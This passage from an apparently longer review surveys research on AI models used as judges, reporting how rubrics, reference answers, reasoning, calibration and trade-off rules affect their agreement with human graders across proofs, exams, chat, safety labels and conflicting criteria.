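A marking scheme can also be too narrow, since a valid proof may take another route. The experts could give credit for such proofs. With both documents in the prompt, o3 did better when its instructions also allowed this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme literally.

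A judge with a scheme still has to decide whether a step is correct. In the cases Ma and colleagues inspected, their best judge sometimes treated a fatal error as a minor gap, or rewarded a proof for following the scheme's outline even though the proof's central claim was false.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that a rubric hardly helped Qwen3-30B judge whether competition proofs were correct. Without one, the model accepted almost every proof, so only 23% of those it accepted were correct. A rubric raised that share to 24%. A stricter prompt with no rubric raised it to 58%, though the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs. On problems with a whole-number answer, however, the rubric raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 60% to 92%, presumably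 because the model could compare the final number with the right one.

Student work seems to be harder to judge than model-written work. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four judges scored 224 high-school exam answers using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. They gave exactly the expert's score on 26% to 38% of the answers, while a second person with the same rubric did so on 82% of a sample of 50. The judges matched the expert on 37% to 68% of model-written answers to the same problems, so the results above on model-written proofs may overstate how well judges would score classroom work.

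Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by two points or more on 64 student answers. In 26 of these, the main problem was how it penalized errors. It often gave partial credit after a calculation mistake where the rubric gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Mao and colleagues didn't test the judges without a rubric, so the study can't show how much the rubric helped.

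### Reference answers instead of criteria

If the difficulty is in checking, giving the judge the right answer may be enough. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six judges (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same answers under three conditions. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between judges and noise.

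| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference, but removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and more generous. The effect of removing both depended on whether a judge could work out the answer on its own. On the mathematics question and one civics question, the judges separated good answers from weak ones as clearly with no guidance as with the full rubric. On questions that only the official answer could settle, the spread between answers fell to about a third of what it was with the full rubric.

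Reasoning effort also mattered more when judges didn't have the official answer. With the full rubric, raising a judge's effort changed its average score by less than 0.01 of full marks. With no guidance, raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort from low to high brought its scores closer to the judges' earlier consensus, from 0.143 of full marks away to 0.114.

This experiment was small, and only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the answers. No human examiner graded the answers, so the reliability figures measure only how much the judges agreed with each other. On the set's three writing tasks, which had no official answer, the essays' average scores differed by at most 4% of full marks under every condition, even when the rubric had 26 levels. Lin notes that the essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

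Lin's finding that most of the benefit comes from the official answer seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that a marking scheme helps more than a reference solution. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A judge can compare a short exam answer directly with the official one, but a reference proof doesn't show how many points an unfinished attempt deserves, and a correct proof may be very different from the reference.

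### RM-R1: criteria for chat, solutions for reasoning

Most chatbot requests come without an official answer or a marking scheme, so the judge in *RM-R1* has to produce its own standard. Following a prompt called Chain-of-Rubrics, it first classifies the request as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, the judge writes criteria for that request, gives them percentage weights, justifies them and compares the two responses. For reasoning, which includes maths and code, it solves the problem and compares the responses with its solution.

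In one chat example, the user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It chooses a shorter list with explanations over a longer list that it rates as partly inaccurate. A judge trained without one of the training stages leaves accuracy out of its rubric and chooses the longer list. But an accuracy criterion helps only if the judge can identify the typical symptoms, so some chat requests also involve checking an answer.

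An ablation with Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, a set of paired responses, tests the parts of the method. Each row after the first adds one step. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + self-written rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
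| + sorting the tasks | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + examples of good reasoning | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Self-written rubrics made no real difference on reasoning tasks. They raised accuracy by about one point on safety and on hard chat, where the gain amounts to fewer than five of the 456 pairs. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 2.1 points when the judge began sorting the tasks by type and solving reasoning problems itself. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect than either change.

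Results on RM-Bench, a test with more maths and code, also suggest that a judge's skill at checking doesn't come from rubrics. The table compares two RM-R1 judges of the same size. One started from an ordinary Qwen model and used the full Chain-of-Rubrics prompt. The other started from a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Starting model (32B) | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
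|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

The second judge was 11.6 points better on maths and 7.3 points better on code, but slightly worse on chat. Its prompt was only to pick the better response, with no request for a rubric or a solution. Its advantage therefore came from the reasoning ability it started with, which helped it check answers but didn't help it judge chat.

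### JudgeLRM and the limits of supervised fine-tuning

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning to train judges. The judges reason about two responses and score each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. These general criteria are the same for every request.

The reward has four parts:

- *Format:* 1 point for a correctly formatted answer, with penalties for errors.
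- *Order:* 2 points for the right winner (or a correct tie), −1.5 otherwise.
- *Closeness:* 1 point if both scores are exactly right, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
- *Confidence:* 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as the true gap.

If the correct scores are 8 and 5, a judge that gives those scores earns the maximum reward of 4.2. Answering 8 and 4 earns 3.8, while 7 and 5 earns 3.6, because the last part of the reward favors exaggerating a difference over understating it. Reversing the scores to 5 and 8 earns −0.5. As with RuAE, the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning.

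Chen and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning is less useful when judging takes reasoning. They divided PandaLM, a set of everyday requests with human verdicts, into five domains and estimated the share of samples in each that needed reasoning. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall, with 100 being a perfect score. The gain from fine-tuning fell by about 4 F1 points for every 10 percentage points that share rose. With only five domains and a loose fit (R² = 0.53), a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in six.

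The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger. JudgeLRM-7B's advantage over the fine-tuned model grew with the share of samples that needed reasoning, and the fit was much closer (R² = 0.95), though again across five domains. Overall F1 was 59.8 for the original 7B model, 68.0 for the fine-tuned one, 75.1 for JudgeLRM-7B and 72.5 for DeepSeek-R1. The domains have names such as "office productivity" and "entertainment and media", so the samples classed as needing reasoning probably include both weighing many aspects and checking an answer. The experiment did not vary the criteria, so it can't show whether better criteria would have had the same effect as the training.

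Chen and colleagues also tried giving the judge a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens (short pieces of text) and a penalty for hitting the length limit. This made the judge worse, lowering its F1 from 75.1 to 71.3.

### Can longer reasoning replace criteria?

Some models can answer either directly or after a long chain of reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the two modes in Qwen3 models on three sets of paired responses. Reasoning helped most on maths and code, but it helped little and sometimes hurt on safety and factual knowledge. Their examples suggest that reasoning is useful when a judge has to verify something, unnecessary when the better response is obvious, and harmful when it leads the judge to consider irrelevant factors. *Multi-Crit* (2025) similarly reports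 that judges that handle images as well as text show larger gains from reasoning on verifiable problems than on open-ended ones.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added rubrics and reference answers to the comparison. Each subset of RewardBench had its own rubrics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference answers. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

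| Condition | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Direct answer with rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Direct answer with reference | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning, no additions | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

On the reasoning subset (maths and code), the rubric added 1.5 points, the reference answer 8.6 and the judge's own reasoning 19. On safety, the rubric gave the best result. Whether a response is safe depends on a policy about what to refuse, and a model can't infer someone else's policy by reasoning longer. The rubric also gave the 1.7B model its best safety result, but the 0.6B model did worse with it than without it, so a judge needs some ability to use written criteria. Jayarao and colleagues' main results don't include a judge that both reasons and has a rubric, so they don't show whether one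 makes the other unnecessary.

A March 2026 study from Meta, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, has the same omission. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, but gave rubrics only to a 14B judge that answers directly. Before fine-tuning, rubrics raised this judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect. After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 87.8 to 89.7, probably because the judge had already learned most of the standard from the training scores.

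Longer reasoning had a comparable effect. Fine-tuned 8B judges reached 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. So a smaller judge with long reasoning matched a larger one with rubrics. But gpt-oss-120b supplied the scores, the rubrics and the reasoning that the 8B judges learned from, so the experiment shows two ways to copy one model's judgments without testing how close either would come to people's.

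Ma and colleagues' proof experiment includes the missing combination, although they designed it for another purpose. Five of their six judges are reasoning models, and a marking scheme reduced the error of all five by at least a third. In RubricBench, too, human rubrics greatly improved judges that can reason at length, including on science and code. Reasoning can replace a criterion when the judge can work out the information in it, such as the answer to a solvable maths problem. The judge still needs a criterion for what it can't work out, such as how an examiner divides seven points or what a user wanted but didn't write down.

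### Which kind of complexity the claim fits

All four of Meng and Mao's datasets involve weighing or rating, not verifying a calculation, proof or program, so their claim about complex analysis can apply only to weighing. Essay scoring gives the claim some support, at least in comparison with criteria the models wrote themselves. Without learned rules, DeepSeek-R1 scored essays well but QwQ scored them badly, so reasoning alone was not a reliable substitute for the rules.

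The claim shouldn't extend to checking answers, because a single rule for a whole dataset can require a valid proof but can't include a condition specific to one problem, such as r₁ ≠ r₂. To learn such a condition, the search would need many graded answers to the same problem. An exam board has those, but someone judging one-off requests to a chatbot doesn't, and would benefit more from a reference answer or a judge that can solve the problem than from a longer list of general criteria.

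## Whether judges follow the criteria they are given

Written criteria can improve a verdict only if the judge uses them. One way to test this is to change the criteria and see whether the verdicts change to match. This is a better test than measuring agreement with people, because a judge that ignores the criteria will still agree with people if it learned a similar standard in training.

### Changing the definition of "unsafe"

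In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran this test on judges that label chatbot requests as safe or unsafe. The right label depends on local policy. A request about alcohol may be acceptable in one country but not in another, and journalists need to write about violence that a general chatbot may have to avoid.

They tested 13 judges: ten general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three models trained specifically to judge safety. The main dataset has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Annotators recorded the topic and severity of each request, so Alloula and colleagues could work out the correct label under any definition based on the same topics. They compared five conditions:

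- *No definition.*
- *Standard.* A request is unsafe if it is high-severity in one of five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate. Neutral information is generally safe.
- *Altered, version A.* Anything about self-harm is safe, and anything about sex is unsafe.
- *Altered, version B.* Any mention of the five categories is unsafe, even a question about where to find help with self-harm.
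- *Absurd.* Only mentions of ball sports are unsafe.

Giving judges the standard definition instead of none changed their accuracy by at most 0.02. Under the altered definitions, judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%, and accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

The comparison of 5% with 15% is a little unfair, because it assumes the judges started with the right verdicts. Under the standard definition, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and on unsafe requests) was 67%. A judge that had wrongly called a harmless question about self-harm unsafe would be right under version B without changing its verdict. Still, the judges failed to apply the new definitions. Their balanced accuracy against the new labels was 57.5% for version A and 54.1% for version B, and guessing would give 50%.

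Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges would follow an absurd definition of "unsafe" under which any answer about ball sports counted as unsafe. They used 240 chatbot answers, 100 of them about ball sports, and scored the judges against this definition. Judges given the standard definition of "unsafe" scored 58%, the same as calling every answer safe. When given the sports definition, most scored above 95%, so most judges can follow an unfamiliar definition, at least a simple one.

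### How training affects the verdict

Alloula and colleagues explain these results by dividing judging into two steps. The judge first works out what a request contains, then decides which label that content should get. For the second step, training gives the judge a *prior*, a leaning towards one label before it considers the stated definition. The definition is evidence that can shift this leaning, roughly as in Bayes' rule:

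odds after reading the definition = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a judge starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a certain self-harm request is unsafe, and is then given a definition that makes the request safe. If the definition counts as evidence of 10 to 1 for "safe", the odds are still 9.9 to 1 for "unsafe" and the verdict does not change. A judge with no initial leaning would end up with odds of 10 to 1 for "safe". These numbers are invented. Alloula and colleagues infer the priors from the judges' behaviour and do not measure them directly.

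If the words "safe" and "unsafe" trigger the prior, neutral labels should weaken it. To test this, Alloula and colleagues asked judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, using the same definitions but not mentioning safety. When the definitions were altered, judges changed more than twice as many verdicts with the neutral labels as with the original ones. Accuracy under the standard definition was about the same with either set of labels.

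The extra changes weren't always correct. Balanced accuracy on version A rose from 57.5% to 68.1% in the main test. Across all the datasets and both altered definitions, it rose in eight of ten comparisons, but six of those gains were under 4 points. In one case it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. The new prompt also explained what belonged in each category for each topic, so clearer instructions may explain part of the effect.

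A change in a judge's verdicts when its criteria change is weak evidence that it follows them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four judges reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewording of a policy as to meaningful changes in it.

Judges can also be influenced by their associations with the numbers on a scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed scoring scales so that, for example, 1 meant excellent instead of 5. They then converted the scores back and measured how often these matched the scores from the normal scale. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, the baseline was the agreement between two runs on the normal scale. Reversal lowered agreement by more than 0.02 in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90% of the time on the normal scale but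 matched it only 65% of the time after reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%.

One of Alloula and colleagues' results is harder to explain by priors. They also applied the sports definition to the 779 ordinary requests, which made all of them safe, even the truly harmful ones. The prior should be strongest for the harmful requests, yet most judges correctly labelled everything safe. The main exceptions were the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, which got 15% to 45% wrong, and Nemotron, one of the specialized safety judges. Perhaps a rule about ball sports is harder to confuse with the familiar definition than a slightly altered version is. Some developers may also train their models to resist changed definitions, since a judge that accepts any policy is easier to manipulate.

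### How much detail a rubric needs

While the safety experiments changed what the criteria required, other studies keep the standard the same and vary how much of it they tell the judge. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, used eight datasets in which people had rated texts on a total of 34 criteria. One prompt requested only a quality score, another named the criterion, and a third added a definition and a description of what earned each score.

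GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 with the bare request, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full rubric. Naming the criterion helped, but the rest of the rubric added almost nothing. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.256 to 0.294 and then 0.352 across the same three prompts, while Phi-3 did worse with the full rubric (0.334) than with the name alone (0.367).

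The table shows the average across models for each dataset.

| Dataset | Bare request | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter (stories) | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Hanna (stories) | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| Roscoe (step-by-step reasoning) | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| TopicalChat (conversations) | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
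| Flask (knowledge and problem solving) | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| InstruSum (summaries to order) | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| OpinSummEval (summaries of reviews) | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |

Full rubrics helped most with judging stories, where the criteria include unusual ones such as surprise and empathy, and with finding errors in reasoning. They helped little with judging ordinary text quality. On SummEval, the best predictor of human ratings was *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. It used no prompt and had a correlation of 0.408 with the ratings.

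Harmlessness showed the largest gain of any single criterion, with the correlation rising from 0.486 with the bare request to 0.928 with the full rubric. But perplexity had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on the same criterion, which suggests that the comparison used very few texts.

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, seem to conclude the opposite, that criteria are crucial. They used BiGGen-Bench, a set of chatbot tasks with detailed, hand-written criteria for each item, and removed the criteria, the reference answer or both from the judge's prompt. The table shows how the judge's scores correlated with human scores.

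| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies removed different things. Yamauchi and colleagues' criteria include both the quality to judge and the descriptions of the scores, so removing them is like going from Murugadoss and colleagues' full rubric to the bare request. GPT-4 Turbo's performance fell by 0.055 with that change, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.075 in Yamauchi and colleagues' study when it still had a reference answer. The studies also agree that detailed descriptions of every score add little. Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five.

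The remaining difference probably comes from the criteria themselves. A model can judge a summary's fluency to some extent without criteria, but it can't infer what a benchmark's designers wanted from a particular answer. A reference answer supplies some of the same information as the criteria, which would explain why criteria helped GPT-4o twice as much when it had no reference answer (0.151 compared with 0.075).

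Recent reasoning models also gain little from detail on familiar tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with short prompts, medium prompts, and long prompts that explained each score and gave examples. When the judges rated how positive or negative a sentence was, prompt length barely affected their agreement with people, which stayed between 0.963 and 0.964 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On toxicity, a more subjective quality, agreement rose from 0.910 to 0.941. Most of that gain came from correcting ratings on one scale, from −3 to 3, on which judges with short prompts overrated toxicity.

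Detailed instructions can also change the kind of errors a judge makes without reducing their number. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same models check answers to difficult questions against the correct answers, using a short prompt and a long one. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on prompt length. With the short prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52% with the long one. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, which could matter to someone who needs a strict judge. The accuracy figures are less certain because the verdicts counted as correct came partly from a consensus of the same judges.

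### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A judge that applies a criterion has to compare it with the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether answers met individual criteria from HealthBench and from ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions. They then trained a small classifier to predict the pass-or-fail verdicts from the text of each criterion, without access to the response. The classifier did better than chance on both benchmarks, with scores above 0.8 in some cases.

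That result alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses. A criterion that requires an exact drug dose is harder to meet than one that requires a polite tone, so even a perfect judge would fail more responses on the first. A classifier could learn this difference from the wording of the criteria. Bagaria and colleagues recognized that difficulty could explain the result and ran two further tests that avoid this problem.

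In the first test, another model wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. In the second test, the answer stayed the same and the criterion was reversed. The verdict should always have flipped, but did so for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma and 32.2% of answers by Llama.

These results are very poor, but they may not apply to stronger judges than Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Mistral-7B, which wrote the opposing answers and criteria, is also small and may have made mistakes that a manual check missed. *RubricEval* (2026) tested stronger judges on individual criteria and found that GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 still struggled on its harder cases. Judges were more accurate when they reasoned explicitly and when they judged one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist.

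Consistent verdicts don't prove that a judge is applying the criteria. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four judges repeatedly check whether texts written for human resources departments followed their instructions. The verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often changed. For word limits, as few as 19% of runs gave the most common reason. This measure is strict, since it treats "155 words" and "156 words" as different reasons even though both are under a limit of 200. But a judge that gives different counts for the same text isn't counting reliably, and its verdict could easily be wrong when a text is close to the limit. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for such checks.

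### RULERS: quoted evidence and calibrated scores

A judge's use of criteria is easier to check when the judge must give evidence for each decision. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a three-stage method that requires such evidence and leaves the judge model unchanged.

A language model first turns the human rubric into a checklist with rules for what counts as evidence. The program then locks the checklist so that the judge uses the same version for every text. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion can shift depending on which other criteria the judge assesses with it. Locking the checklist doesn't prevent this, but it keeps the set of criteria constant.

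Next, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules. It then adds up the marks for each aspect of quality and divides by the highest possible total. If the four items for organization get 2, 2, 1 and 0, the result is 5/8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that is 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to 4.

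Finally, RULERS uses 200 human-graded texts to convert the judge's scores to the human scale. A regression learns to combine the scores for different aspects, including their squares and products, into one number. RULERS then matches percentiles, so a text whose number is higher than 70% of those in the graded set gets the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores.

RULERS had the highest QWK of the five methods in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and model. The exceptions were the two Llama models on SummHF, a set of summaries. To see how much of the gain came from calibration, Hong and colleagues also calibrated plain scores on the same 200 texts. These are the QWKs for GPT-4o-mini.

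| Dataset | Plain scoring | Plain scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG (text generated from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Calibration alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement. Hong and colleagues attribute the rest to the locked checklist and the evidence, but the comparison isn't quite equal. Plain scoring gives calibration only one score per text, while RULERS gives it a score for each aspect, which it can weight using the human grades. On ASAP 2.0, RULERS brought all four judge models to between 0.68 and 0.72, even though their plain scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. This convergence suggests that the regression produces much of the improvement.

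Removing the evidence requirement lowered QWK on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05. These drops are about the size of the margins of error, so it is uncertain whether requiring evidence improves accuracy. Evidence still helps a teacher check a score, although a genuine quotation may not support the judge's decision.

RULERS shows that a rubric and 200 graded texts can produce much better scores than a rubric alone. It is weaker evidence that the judge follows the rubric more closely, because calibration can correct scores without changing how the judge evaluates the text.

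### When written criteria make a difference

These studies suggest that criteria help most when they supply a standard that the model lacks but will follow. There is good evidence for the first condition. Criteria added almost nothing where models already had a suitable standard, as with the usual definition of safety, the tone of a sentence or the fluency of a summary. The ball-sports rule, the criteria for unusual qualities in stories and the hand-written criteria in BiGGen-Bench helped much more.

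Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts. They gave judges explanations of slang and events that emerged after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to know about. Across 194 requests that depended on this knowledge, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual requests did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms.

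The evidence that judges resist criteria that conflict with their training is less clear. The results with altered safety definitions and neutral labels support this hypothesis, but most judges called harmful requests safe under the sports definition. Human rubrics also greatly improved safety judgments in RubricBench. This is compatible with the hypothesis because those rubrics often required a refusal, which developers already train models to give, while the altered definitions went against that training.

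The hypothesis also leaves out ability. If judges needed only a standard, full rubrics should have helped most on the datasets where Murugadoss and colleagues' judges agreed least with people. But agreement was lowest on InstruSum, and the full rubric lowered it slightly further. Across their eight datasets, the correlation between agreement when judges were given only the criterion's name and the gain from the full rubric is only about −0.2. As with maths proofs, a judge can know what to look for and still be unable to find it. GPT-4's ratings of logical correctness had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, while Llama 3 70B's had a correlation of only 0.34 and were high for many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B's failure to distinguish answers that met a criterion from answers that violated it also looks more like inability than resistance, since the test didn't require it to go against its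 training.

To test resistance, researchers would need to measure it separately from the outcome. Otherwise, they could attribute any failure to follow the criteria to resistance. They could first record a judge's verdicts without criteria, then check whether it follows new criteria less often on texts where its original verdicts were more consistent. They would also need to confirm that the judge can apply the same criteria under neutral labels.

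Training may make judges better at following the criteria they are given. *RewardAnything* (2025) treats following a stated principle as a skill for judges to learn, and includes a benchmark that tests whether they can adapt to principles given in plain language. People whose standards differ from the model's most need written criteria, but the criteria will work least well for them until judges follow stated principles reliably.

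## When criteria conflict and nothing says which matters more

A judge can follow its criteria perfectly and still have no basis for choosing a winner. Suppose one student's letter about computers has stronger evidence and another's is better organized. If the rubric lists evidence and organization but has no rule for weighing one against the other, it doesn't determine which letter is better.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies what judges do when criteria conflict and nothing ranks them. It uses the term *silent value completion* for cases where a judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't determine, without declaring the extra assumption this requires.

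### A travel question with two possible winners

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking, which is free, or the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends one option. The table shows how the responses do on four criteria, with two possible sets of weights.

| Criterion | A | B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
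| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

The rubric allows both sets of weights, so it doesn't justify either winner. More careful scoring wouldn't help, because the passes and fails are not in doubt.

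Pan and colleagues consider a verdict supported only if every allowed weighting picks the same winner. For each criterion, let x be A's score minus B's, and let w be the criterion's weight. A's lead over B is then

lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where d is the number of criteria. A wins if its smallest lead under any allowed weighting is above zero, and B wins if A's largest lead is below zero. Otherwise, the rubric supports no winner. In the travel example, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to 0.40.

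The test comes from decision theory. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls an option *necessarily* preferred if it is at least as good as the alternative under every way of valuing the options that fits the decision maker's stated preferences. It is *possibly* preferred if this holds under at least one of them. Each travel response is possibly preferred to the other, but neither is necessarily preferred.

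If we know only that every criterion has a positive weight, the test becomes the *strict Pareto rule*, under which a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Narrowing the range of allowed weights can produce more verdicts, but it can't reverse any.

Criteria conflict fairly often in real data. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from two safety datasets on 21 principles, one at a time. For 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses.

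### TradeoffBench: can judges leave a conflict undecided?

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges withhold judgment when criteria conflict. A program writes the responses to simple tasks, so the correct result on each of five criteria is known. In one task, responses A and B both correctly identify whether 66 or 11 is larger, use the right format and include a required word. Only A gives all the required supporting facts, but only B stays within the word limit.

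In the main test, the judges saw a list of results, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", instead of the responses. Their instructions spelled out the strict Pareto rule, required the answer "underdetermined" if each response had an advantage, and prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting. A judge therefore only had to check whether the list contained both "A only" and "B only".

Six open-weight models, tested without reasoning, each gave the right answer for all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs. But they named winners in many of the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted.

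| Judge | Named a winner | Same winner with A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

Many of these choices depended on position. In 766 of the conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked the response labelled A in both orders. Across the models, 577 choices stayed with the same response after the swap, and all favoured the response that won more criteria. These judges were applying the majority rule that the instructions had prohibited, or something that gave the same results.

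Turning on reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Pan and colleagues tested three models on every possible combination of results for five criteria, in several layouts. The models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 conflicts with reasoning off and in 2 with it on. In one of those 2, Qwen3-8B missed a criterion. In the other, EXAONE's reasoning identified a four-to-one conflict, but the model still named the option that won on four criteria.

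### When the prompt has no trade-off rule

Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule about conflicts, but many rubrics don't contain one. Pan and colleagues tested a stronger judge, GPT-6.1-sol, with and without such a rule, giving it the actual responses for 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the strict Pareto rule in the prompt, it named no winner in any of the 400 cases. When they instead asked it to compare the responses on each criterion and then overall, without saying how to resolve conflicts, it named a winner in 176 cases (44%), even though it could still answer "underdetermined".

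In 119 of those 176 cases, GPT-6.1-sol's output included no premise that would justify the choice, such as a claim that one criterion mattered more. Its comparisons on all five criteria were correct in 153 cases, so misreading the responses can't explain most of the verdicts. How often it named a winner depended mainly on how many criteria each response won.

| Criteria won by each response | Cases | Winner named |
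|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the judge named a winner and one response had won more criteria, it chose that response. It therefore seems to have assumed equal weighting without saying so, which is a sensible guess when one response wins four criteria to one. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, so the judge was still following instructions when it gave none. On real chatbot responses, it explained its choices more often. It named a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported, and stated a premise in 29 of them.

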